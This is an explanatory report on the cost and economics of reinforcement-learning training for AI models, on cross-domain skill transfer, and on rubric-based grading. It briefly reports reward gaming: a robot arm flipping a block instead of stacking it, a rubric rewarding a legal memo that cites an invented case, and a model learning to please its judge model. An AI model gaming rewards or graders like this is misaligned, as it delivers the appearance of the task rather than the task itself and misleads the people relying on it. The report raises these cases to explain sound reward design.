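Using old results avoids the wait, and it can work very well. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from a public database of about 170,000 structures that were carefully checked and in a standard form. Most chemical records are less orderly, and Kourabi and Patel note that published papers often disagree even on basic questions.

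Scientists also rarely publish failures. In Scientific American, Brad Ringeisen, who directs a genomics institute in California, puts the failure rate of experiments at 90%. If scientists ran 1,000 experiments at that rate and published half of the 100 successes and 2% of the 900 failures, the record would contain 50 successes and 18 failures. A model trained on this record would predict that 74% of such experiments work, instead of 10%. It would also have few examples of what goes wrong.

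Old laboratory notebooks can supply some of the missing data on failed experiments. *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016) describes a model trained on one laboratory's unpublished failures as well as its successes. When the researchers used it to choose conditions for making new crystals, 89% of its predictions were correct. Automated laboratories also help because they record every result. The A-Lab kept data on the 17 compounds it failed to make, and GPT-5 received results from mixtures that produced almost no protein.

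But if a model proposes a temperature or an ingredient that nobody has tested, even a complete record contains no reward for it. A developer then has to predict the result, with the same risks as in ether0's training, or run the experiment.

### Robots in simulation and in the real world

Robotics researchers can also choose between calculating a result and waiting for a physical one. In a simulator, thousands of copies of a robot can practise at once, often faster than real time, without breaking anything. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. The skill then carried over to the real robot.

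Handling objects is harder to simulate. A small error in the simulated friction of a surface, stiffness of a cable or delay of a camera can make a grip that works in simulation fail on a real robot. Engineers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. They can reduce it with domain randomisation, which varies these settings during training so that the real world resembles one more variation. OpenAI used this method in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). After about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand solved cubes that needed 15 turns in 60% of trials, but cubes that needed 26 turns in only 20%. A conventional program chose the turns, so these failures came from handling the cube.

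Engineers also have to build the simulation, which means modelling each object, estimating its weight and friction, and deciding how widely to vary those values. They usually write the reward as well. A robot that moves at random will almost never pick up a cup, so they may add smaller rewards for reaching towards it and touching it. Each added reward gives the robot another way to earn rewards without doing the task, as with the arm that flipped a block instead of stacking it.

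Language models can do some of this work. In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 wrote reward programs and revised them based on training results. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The comparison took place in simulation, and a better reward doesn't correct a simulator that models friction unrealistically.

Training on the real robot avoids the gap. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes robots that learn tasks such as inserting computer parts into a circuit board. A person first demonstrates the task, then watches the robot practise and takes over when it goes wrong. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded in nearly every attempt. If each attempt takes 15 seconds, a robot can make only 480 in two hours. That can be enough because the task is narrow, the demonstrations provide a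 good start and the algorithm reuses data from earlier attempts. Two hours of supervision per task is practical, but a person could not supervise millions of attempts at thousands of tasks.

In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence used a similar mixture of demonstrations, corrections and practice to train robots for longer jobs, including folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. By its own account, learning from experience more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs and roughly halved the failure rate. The method still depended on people to demonstrate and correct the work.

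### When physical work is easier than office work

A robot that inserts a part gets a clear result within seconds. Some office work takes far longer to score. An insurer may not know for years whether it charged enough for a policy, and a company that changes its hiring process has to wait to see how the new employees perform. Neither can go back and try dozens of other decisions under the same conditions. Developers could train a model on simulated customers or employees, but these may be even less realistic than the simulated friction used to train robots.

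Industrial processes often have the instruments that such office work lacks. Sensors may already record temperature, pressure and flow every second, and a program could turn these measurements into a reward. But mistakes in a running plant can be dangerous, so most practice would have to take place in a simulator or within strict limits. A model could learn to control the temperature of a tank of water from a fairly simple simulation, while a reaction that nobody can predict accurately would still need experiments.

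## What does it cost to train an AI for a new domain, and when does it pay?

Even where every attempt is slow and expensive, training can be worthwhile if the work is valuable enough.

### A break-even rule

An AI company that wants to train a model for a new domain has to build environments, write tasks and pay for the attempts:

$$\text{training cost} = E + N\,(w + a\,r\,c)$$

Here *E* is the cost of building the environments, *N* the number of tasks, *w* the cost of writing one task, *a* the number of attempts at each task in one training run, *r* the number of training runs that use each task, and *c* the cost of one attempt.

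The return comes from wages that customers no longer have to pay:

$$\text{return} = Y\,(W\,s\,k - R)$$

*W* is the yearly wage bill for the work, *s* is the share of the work that the model takes over, and *k* is the share of the saving that the AI company keeps. Customers keep the rest, which gives them a reason to buy. *R* is the yearly cost of running the model for them, and *Y* is the number of years before a newer model makes the training obsolete. Training pays if the return is larger than the cost. This rule leaves out interest, marketing and the researchers' salaries, so a real project needs a somewhat larger return.

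Training costs the same however many customers use the model, but running costs grow with each one. If running the model costs more than customers pay, more customers mean a bigger loss. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that this problem tends not to last, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls fast.

### What environments and tasks cost

AI companies buy many of their environments from specialised suppliers. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. The buyer can reuse a copy to train later models without paying again. If a copy supports 300 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds about $67 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 copy adds $1,000.

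Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though a few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, enough to buy 300 to 500 tasks at $1,000 each. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, so one exclusive sale earns a supplier about the same as selling to four or five laboratories.

Training runs can use far more tasks than such a contract provides. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent on about 120,000 environments. At $1,000 each, these would have cost $120 million, which helps explain why developers build pipelines that make tasks automatically.

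### What the attempts cost

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the computing cost of a task in August 2025. An attempt at a problem in SWE-bench Verified produced about 20,000 tokens, but in their experience the newest training tasks already took about 100,000. Epoch AI had observed a fivefold increase in length per year, so they expected about 500,000 tokens a year later. They priced these at $15 per million, which was what xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model:

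- one attempt: 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $7.50
- one training run with 64 attempts: $480
- five runs, since companies reuse tasks in research and in later models: $2,400

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a much lower estimate in its post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). It guesses that a long attempt at a hard software task costs between $0.10 and $1 and that a company makes 100 to 1,000 attempts, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. Erdil and colleagues' 320 attempts fall within Redwood's range, so the disagreement is about the price of one attempt. At Redwood's prices, 320 attempts would cost $32 to $320 per task.

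Some of the gap comes from the length of the attempts. At $15 per million tokens, a dollar buys about 67,000 tokens, and many training tasks take fewer tokens than the hardest ones. Some also comes from the token price, because $15 includes the seller's profit. If the computing costs a third of that, an attempt of 500,000 tokens costs $2.50 instead of $7.50. Erdil and colleagues use the full price because the company could have sold the same computing to customers. This is reasonable when demand exceeds capacity, but computing that would otherwise be idle costs the company less.

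A commenter on Redwood Research's blog instead thought Redwood's estimate was 10 to 100 times too low. None of the people who disagreed had published costs from a real training run, which could have settled the question.

### Do expensive attempts justify expensive tasks?

Erdil and colleagues argue that a company that spends $2,400 on training with a task should not save money by buying a $100 task, because a poor task wastes the computing. Their company sells carefully made tasks, so they benefit if AI labs agree.

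Faulty tasks make the argument plausible. OpenAI's researchers judged 27.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro to be broken. If a training collection had the same share and the model learned nothing from the broken tasks, a company that spends $2,400 per task on attempts would waste an average of about $658 per task (0.274 × $2,400), so it could pay up to that much more per task for a collection without faults. If the attempts cost only $320 per task, the limit would be $88. Quality could be worth more than this, because tasks that teach bad habits do more harm than tasks that teach nothing, and a realistic task may teach more than one that is merely free of faults.

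Erdil and colleagues go further and expect spending per task to rise in proportion to spending on computing. That would make sense only if additional money kept improving the tasks. An expensive training run needs good tasks, but they could still cost a small fraction of what the computing costs.

Reported budgets suggest that environments still cost less than computing. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They put OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 at about $19 billion. The two companies differ in size, and the OpenAI figure covers more than reinforcement learning, but the gap is large. Redwood Research calculates that $1 billion could buy a million environments at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

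In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that laboratories would favour quality over quantity within about a year and would probably soon spend a few thousand dollars per task on their flagship models. Barber and Denain reported a usual price of $200 to $2,000, based on interviews from around the start of 2026. Spending had not reached the predicted level at that point, although the upper end of the range was close. The interviews took place months before the forecast's deadline of about August 2026, so they can't show what laboratories were paying by then.

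### Generating environments automatically

Software companies can already make bug-fixing tasks for a few cents each because the code and its tests exist. Making a new environment from scratch is harder. *AutoEnv* (2025) describes a system in which language models build environments with levels, much like those in a video game. The system turns a written description into a formal specification of the rules, what the agent can observe and how the world looks. Coding agents then write the program, run it and use the error messages to fix it until it works or their budget runs out.

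The system discards environments that crash or hang, then checks whether the rest can reliably produce valid levels. Finally, two agents built on different language models try each environment. If the more capable agent does no better than the weaker one, the reward may be close to random. This comparison can't show whether the environment is realistic.

Redwood Research expected AI to gradually speed up work on training environments. Its 2025 guess was that people need a few days to make a good new class of environments, and that an AI would need to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take people 24 hours to do this mostly alone. It guessed that AI might reach that level in three years. METR estimated in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, but that estimate is for 50% success, which is an easier standard.

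Automatic generation reduces *E* and *w* but not the cost of the attempts. A task that costs $1,000 to write and $2,400 to train on would still cost $2,400 if the writing were free.

### Software and chemistry compared

The table applies the rule to software engineering and bench chemistry. The worker counts and wages are round figures close to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 data. In both domains, the model trains on 10,000 tasks and makes 320 attempts at each over five runs. The $50 cost per chemistry attempt is an assumption.

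| | Software | Bench chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1.7 million | 85,000 |
| Average yearly wage | $140,000 | $90,000 |
| Yearly wage bill | $238 billion | $7.65 billion |
| Environments | $6 million (20 copies of complex products) | $20 million (10 automated laboratories) |
| Price of writing a task | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of one attempt | $7.50 | $50 |
| Cost of 320 attempts | $2,400 | $16,000 |
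| Total training cost | $40 million | $190 million |
| Share of the work needed to break even | 0.06% | 8.3% |

The last row assumes that, for two years, the AI company receives 20% of the saved wages and spends 5% of those wages on running the model, which leaves it 15%. Taking over all software work would therefore earn it 2 × $238 billion × 0.15, or $71.4 billion, after running costs, so 0.06% of the work is enough to recover $40 million. The model would have to save each software developer about 80 seconds in a 40-hour week, and each chemist about 3.3 hours.

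The required share is almost 150 times as large in chemistry because training costs 4.75 times as much and the wage bill is 31 times smaller. In this example, the size of the profession matters more than the price of the attempts. The dispute over computing costs hardly affects the result for software. Even if an attempt cost $75, the company would need to take over only about 0.4% of the work.

In chemistry, the price of each attempt can determine whether training pays. An attempt might cost about $6 as one of many mixtures on a shared plate, or $1,000 as a separate experiment.

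| Cost of one chemistry attempt | Total training cost | Share of chemists' work needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $49 million | 2.1% |
| $50 | $190 million | 8.3% |
| $500 | $1.63 billion | 71% |
| $1,000 | $3.23 billion | 141%, so it never pays |

Even at $50, the chemistry estimate is optimistic. The training needs 3.2 million attempts, which would take ten laboratories more than four years at 200 samples a day each. By then the model would probably be out of date. To finish in one year, the company would need 44 laboratories, which would raise the required share to 11%. Customers would also need robots, because a trained model can't do physical lab work. If running costs rose from 5% to 15% of the saved wages, the required share would rise from the original 8.3% to 25%. If running costs reached 20%, the company would have nothing left to pay for the training.

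A company can decide on its tasks in batches. Suppose another 10,000 tasks would let the model take over a further 2% of the work. In software, they would cost $34 million and bring in about $1.4 billion. In chemistry, they would cost $170 million and bring in only $46 million, so the company should stop before buying them. If skills carry over to other domains, income from those domains would help pay for the training.

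### When a discovery is worth more than the wages

Wages are a convenient measure because statistical agencies publish them, but a chemist's discovery can be worth far more than the chemist's salary. The protein mixture that GPT-5 helped find cut the cost by $276 per gram. A manufacturer that achieved the same reduction on 10 kilograms a year would save $2.76 million, roughly the annual wages of 30 chemists.

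For research, it can make more sense to replace the saved wages in the rule with

$$\text{additional discoveries per year} \times \text{average value of a discovery} \times \text{share kept}$$

With the same 20% share and two useful years, the $190 million of chemistry training would pay for itself if the model led to discoveries worth $475 million a year, before running costs. One very successful drug or catalyst could be enough. This may be why investors support automated laboratories that look unprofitable judged by wages alone.

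Only discoveries that people would not have made anyway count towards that sum. A promising molecule also has to pass safety tests and reach the market. If one in 20 succeeds, the model has to find 20 for each product, and the later trials may cost much more than the search. The company may not keep 20% of the value, since its customer may own the patent and competitors can learn from a published result.

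The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives a broader reason to value research above its wage bill. He models a future economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing. Better scientific knowledge makes every other use of computing more productive, so the economy should give science priority in the early years. If computing grows at a rate *g*, output eventually grows at

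$$g\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

where *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With computing growing by 10% a year and *β* equal to 2, output grows by 15% a year. It would grow by only 10% if AI did no research. The formula describes the benefit to the whole economy, most of which no single AI company could collect.

Wages can also overstate the value of automation. For example, Demirer and colleagues found additional apps in the marketplaces, but total app use did not increase. A customer who gets more code without better software has little reason to pay for it.

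### Why one firm can't justify what a seller can

A firm with 100 software developers pays them $14 million a year. If it trained its own model for $40 million and the model did all of their work for two years, the firm would save only $26.6 million after running costs. To break even, it would need about 150 developers if the model did all of their work, or about 1,500 if it did a tenth. The firm would keep the whole saving, while an AI company that sells to the whole profession would keep only 20%, but the AI company would earn that share on the work of 1.7 million developers.

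A single firm can still afford to train a model for a narrower job. Kourabi and Patel describe start-ups that take an existing open model and train it for one customer, for example to extract figures from financial filings. Training on 200 tasks at $200 each, with 320 attempts per task at $1 each, would cost $104,000. The start-ups charge about a fifth of what OpenAI charges for a similar service, and many lose money.

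*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of this problem. It concerns computer vision, which covers work such as inspecting products or reading X-rays, and examines which tasks would be cheaper for a firm to automate rather than which tasks AI could perform in principle. The researchers used a US government database of occupations to identify 420 tasks that depend on vision. They surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate a system would have to be and how much it would cost to collect training examples, and received an average of nine answers per task.

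For each task, they compared the cost of building, maintaining and running a system for five years with the cost of the workers' time. They discounted later years by 5% a year, because money saved later is worth less. One of their examples is a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year in wages. With benefits included, the labour is worth about $95,000 over five years:

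$$\$48{,}000 \times 0.06 \times 5 \times 1.45 \times 4.55 \approx \$95{,}000$$

The factor 1.45 converts wages into the employer's full cost, and 4.55 converts a yearly amount into a discounted five-year total. Svanberg and colleagues assume that a system costs $1.765 million in engineering to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain, which comes to $2.87 million over five years with the same discounting. About 30 such bakeries would have to share the system to cover the engineering cost alone.

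They found that firms could profitably automate only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks. Other assumptions gave these results:

| Assumption | Share of vision-task wages worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much as the worker | 30% |
| Free data and computing, with a small engineering team | 49% |
| One system serves the whole US economy | 88% |

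Sharing the system across firms made far more difference than doubling its value. Even a company the size of Walmart could not profitably automate 15% of its own vision work. Sharing one system within a single industry was enough to get most of the gain. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sellers would reach this scale quickly, because they have to win over each customer, a system for one firm's products may not work for another's, and firms may refuse to share their data.

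The doubling result also shows that using wages to measure a system's value changes the conclusion only a little if the system is worth somewhat more than the worker it replaces. The tested range did not include rare discoveries worth thousands of times a salary.

The cost estimates are the least certain part of the analysis. The engineering figures come from a single project, which involved predicting trends in data, not vision. About 40% of the tasks need more than 95% accuracy, which is outside the range of the data used to derive the cost formula. Under that formula, halving the error rate takes about 300 times as many training examples. A general model that can already do the task needs no such training. The scenario with free data and computing is closer to that situation, and even there, tasks accounting for half of the wages were not worth automating firm by firm.

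Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, written by some of the same researchers, predicts that automation will happen in two phases. Firms will first automate the work that is already worth automating. They will automate the rest only once costs are much lower or the technology is sold in new ways.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by letting firms automate part of a task. It uses a survey of 3,778 people who knew the work to estimate how much human time a system saves at each level of accuracy. The last few percentage points of accuracy are so expensive that firms often do best to stop earlier and have people handle the remaining cases. Firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the wages for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. When many firms use the same system, that percentage rises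 sharply and the best system does most of the task.

The 11% is not directly comparable with the 23% from Svanberg and colleagues, who considered only complete replacement and used a different cost model. But the result suggests that the break-even rule should treat *s*, the share of the work that a model takes over, as partly the company's choice. The most profitable share may be well below 100%.

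### Work that may never be worth automating

Restrepo argues that people may keep some jobs even if AI could do all of them. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't have to. His examples of bottlenecks include energy, logistics and science, and he suggests hospitality, crafts, design and customer support as supplementary work. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

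The reason is that computing always has another use. Suppose a hotel receptionist costs $20 an hour, and the computing needed to do the job equally well could earn $50 an hour in energy research. It is better to employ the receptionist and use the computing for research. Restrepo's argument is about the cost of running an AI, which, unlike the training cost in the bakery example, doesn't shrink when more firms share the system.

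Restrepo's examples of supplementary work are only illustrations, and customer support is a doubtful one. Such work stays with people only if replacing them takes a lot of computing for the wages it saves, and Kourabi and Patel expect AI to automate repetitive call-centre work because it is short and simple. Restrepo doesn't claim to know how many jobs would stay with people for this reason. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, turns the argument into a prediction, but Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility". Keeping the work would not guarantee a good income, since wages in the model can't rise above the cost of the computing that would replace the worker.

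Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, question his assumption that computing will keep growing without limit. They agree that human labour may remain cheaper for a long time, but mainly because AI is still too expensive for many tasks. They cite the vision study, which projected that some tasks would still not be worth automating in 2042 even if costs halved every year. But in the same projection, half of the vision work became worth automating by 2026, so only the tasks least attractive to automate face the long delay.

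They also doubt that output would keep rising in proportion to computing, because materials such as rare minerals could run short. This weakens Restrepo's case for supplementary work. If energy research lacked materials, more computing would earn less there, and using it to replace the receptionist could become worthwhile.

Costs could also fall as better algorithms let AI do the same work with less computing. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the computing used to train language models, or roughly a tripling every year. If the receptionist's work needed a third as much computing, the cost would fall from $50 to about $17, less than the wage. Restrepo assumes that each kind of work requires some minimum amount of computing, however good the algorithm. The number of jobs that survive in his model depends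 on those minimums, which nobody has measured.

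## Do skills carry over to work that is hard to grade?

The break-even rule assumes that a company trains its model separately for each kind of work. If practice on code and mathematics also improves a model at legal advice or planning, the company can train on work where attempts are cheap and sell the model for other work too. Ease of training would then be a poor guide to which work AI automates first.

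Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects reinforcement learning to generalise better as laboratories move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He compared it to pretraining in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of text, which Amodei remembers as fan fiction, and the model did not generalise well. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei says Anthropic builds reinforcement learning environments to get this kind of generalisation, not to teach every skill individually.

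Anyone who expects transfer to make separate training unnecessary has to assume that, in a field like law, models mostly lack general skills, such as checking their own reasoning, and not a sense of what lawyers want. They also have to assume that enough of those skills will carry over to work with different subjects, tools and standards. People who hold the opposite view assume that most of the gain stays in the domains where the model was trained, and that developers won't find a cheap way to grade the other work.

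The dispute is therefore about amounts, and a simple ratio helps to compare the evidence:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{gain on B from training on A}}{\text{gain on B from training on B}}$$

At a ratio of 1, training on A improves the model at B as much as training on B does. At 0 it doesn't help, and below 0 it makes the model worse at B. A high ratio doesn't mean the model is good enough at B to employ, since direct training on B might not achieve that either.

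### Transfer between questions and answers

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of one small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, and a program checked its answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, where a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scored each reply. Both conversation tests in the table measure how often a language model rates the trained model's answer above that of a fixed comparison model.

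| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After conversation | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 0.93 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 | – |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 0.71 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 0.45 |

Training on mathematics improved the model's conversation about half to two-thirds as much as training on conversation directly did. More training on questions with checkable answers doesn't seem to close the gap. A model that other researchers trained on 46 times as many such questions scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. The conversation-trained model wrote longer answers, which judges often favour, but it kept its lead on Arena-Hard when the scoring controlled for length and formatting.

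The first row is more surprising. Practice on conversation, which has no answer key, improved mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may score responses on sound reasoning as well as pleasant style. If so, practice on hard-to-grade work can also improve performance on work that is easy to grade.

An earlier experiment also found broad gains. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used reinforcement learning to train the larger Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. Its score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 on a programming test, and from 45.7 to 53.2 on average across four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. When they trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions instead, the average on those four tests fell to 29.0 or lower. Reinforcement learning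 apparently disturbs a model's other abilities less than imitation does.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Breaking Barriers*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 mathematics problems. It gained 3.1 percentage points on mathematics tests and lost 1.8 points on average elsewhere. Its programming scores improved, but it got worse at a group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Training on code also lowered scores on that group.

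Hu and colleagues conclude that skills transfer between structured subjects but not from them to unstructured ones. However, a third copy, trained on non-mathematical knowledge questions, also got worse at that group of tests while improving at mathematics. Since direct training failed too, these results can't show that a lack of transfer was the problem. A model this small may lack the necessary facts about law or medicine, and rewarding its answers doesn't supply them.

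The starting models may explain some of the disagreement. Yin and Huan both began with models that had only been through pretraining, which often fail to answer questions in a useful form. After mathematics training, Huan's model rose from 10.7 to 65.4 on a planning test, probably in part because it learned how to respond to questions. Hu's main model had already learned this from another reasoning model. Starting models can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Llama model already tuned to follow instructions, and it gained 1.4 points outside mathematics. Still, a model that has already had a lot of mathematics training has made the early gains, and more of the same training will probably add less.

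Transfer also seems to depend on the model's pretraining text. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on six domains separately. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains. They improved little at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output or answering questions about tables unless they trained on the same kind of task. Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining text contains much more mathematics, code and science. If so, transfer should help more with published law than with one company's unwritten procedures, though they tested neither.

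The results also depend on the pair of tasks and their difficulty. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9.1 to 24.1 but impaired its coding. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra even though it hardly learned to play the games. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the harder mathematics problems, the model scored 5.9 points higher on a mathematics competition and 9.2 points lower on simple programming. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well than others, but only some of these studies support that claim.

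### Transfer between tasks with many steps

Most office work takes a series of actions, and the evidence for transfer in such work is much weaker. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model in one of five environments, then tested it in all five. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world.

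| Model | Average gain in the training environment | Average gain in the other four | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 50.7 points | 3.3 points | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 41.5 points | 3.4 points | 0.08 |

Individual results varied widely around these averages. Training in the grid world raised the smaller model's score in the shop from 15.3 to 28.4 and cut the larger model's from 28.6 to 10.3.

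Within one environment, by contrast, skills carried over well. The larger model practised only on easy shopping tasks and gained 60 points on hard ones. Both use the same commands and observation format, whereas each new environment has its own. Part of the gain in the training environment therefore comes from learning its controls, which the model could not learn in any other environment. This makes the ratios look worse than they would for two kinds of work done with the same software.

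*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments at Meta in which training a model in one environment raised its scores there but lowered its scores in unfamiliar environments. The researchers therefore looked for ways to preserve skills the model already had, a more modest aim than teaching it new ones.

All of these models are far smaller than those that leading laboratories sell. Transfer might improve with size, but Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the training domain without a matching gain in other domains.

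### Are the training environments too few and too simple?

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize accept that reinforcement learning produces narrow skills today, but they call this "a data problem, not an algorithms problem". They compare current training to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980, which would have failed however much computing was available. They expect training to produce general abilities as environments become more detailed and varied, much as pretraining did once it had enough text.

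Liu and colleagues' main experiment tests part of this claim. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four environments at a time and looked for features of the training environment that predicted performance in the other three. Environments that gave the model more information to read and required harder planning transferred better. Realism did not predict transfer. For example, practice on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped the model more in a simulated science laboratory than practice in a more realistic household environment did.

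Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, so Liu and colleagues also changed the environments. When they added irrelevant details to what the model saw, without changing the task, its performance elsewhere improved. This supports Mechanize's call for richer environments and counts against the idea that they have to resemble real offices. Realism may still matter because a model also has to practise what its users will ask for.

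The claim about variety is harder to test because a fair comparison needs tasks that none of the models were trained on. Cheng and colleagues came close to such a comparison when they trained models on all six of their domains together. On two broader tests outside those domains, their 7-billion-parameter model scored lower than a model trained mostly on science and similar questions. Their 32-billion-parameter model beat two models trained on mathematics, by 0.2 points on one test and 5.5 on the other. These results support the claim only slightly, because the models being compared differed in more than the variety of their training.

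*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), by Mechanize's founders, proposes getting far more practice material by having models reproduce existing software, a method it calls replication training. The model gets a detailed specification and must write a program that behaves exactly like the original. The grader runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs. A developer could start with small command-line tools and move on to large applications that would take a team months. The founders guessed that broad generalisation might need tasks that would take people about 10,000 years in total.

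The method suits reinforcement learning because the model's work can be checked against the original program, and plenty of software already exists. It would give a model practice at following long instructions precisely and recovering from its own mistakes. Based on Liu and colleagues' findings, the long planning involved should also help skills transfer. But the specification already defines what the software should do, so the model gets no practice at working out what a customer wants. Mechanize would need transfer to supply that skill as well.

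### How a rubric turns a legal memo into a score

Developers who doubt that skills will transfer well enough can try to make the hard-to-grade work gradable. They usually use a *rubric grader*, a language model that scores an attempt against a written list of criteria.

Suppose that a tenant wants to know whether her landlord may keep her deposit, and that the local law gives landlords 30 days to return one. The task is to write a legal memo from the lease and some letters. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Rubrics as Rewards*, training would go like this:

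1. An expert, or a stronger model, writes a good reference memo.
2. A language model turns the reference into 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Each label has a weight.
3. The model in training writes 16 memos.
4. A second language model, the judge, decides whether each memo meets each criterion.
5. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the memo meets and divides by the total weight.
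6. GRPO compares the 16 scores and adjusts the model as usual.

The score in step 5 is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *w* is the weight of a criterion and *c* is 1 if the memo meets it and 0 if not. The table applies Gunjal and colleagues' weights to two invented memos.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the 30-day deadline | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
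| Concludes from the dates that the landlord missed it | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Answers the landlord's complaint about a damaged carpet | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains what the tenant should do next | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates the cost of going to court | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids citing cases that do not exist | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Avoids promising that the tenant will win | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.82** | **0.84** |

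Memo B earns the higher reward because it covers two more points, even though it cites an invented case, which could get a lawyer into serious trouble. Training would push the model towards memos like B. The developer could fix this by giving zero to any memo with an invented case. A program could also look up each citation in a database of judgments, which would be more reliable than using a language model as the judge, since the language model may miss an invented case.

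Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better than fixed weights, perhaps because the judge can treat one terrible fault as decisive. But the developer can no longer see exactly why a memo got its mark.

### Results in medicine and writing

Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. They compared several rewards:

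| How the judge scored training attempts | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall impression | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Grading with a rubric clearly worked better than grading on overall impression. A reference answer without a rubric gave about two-thirds of the same improvement. Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains. A model could write rubrics about as useful as human ones, but someone has to give it a good answer to start from.

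The researchers measured agreement with experts by pairing answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often with a rubric than without one, and small judges improved the most. Spotting a planted change is probably easier than choosing between two natural attempts, as a judge has to do in training.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini judged both the training attempts and the test answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. A multiple-choice science test doesn't have this problem. On that test, training with rubric scores beat training with overall-impression scores by at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

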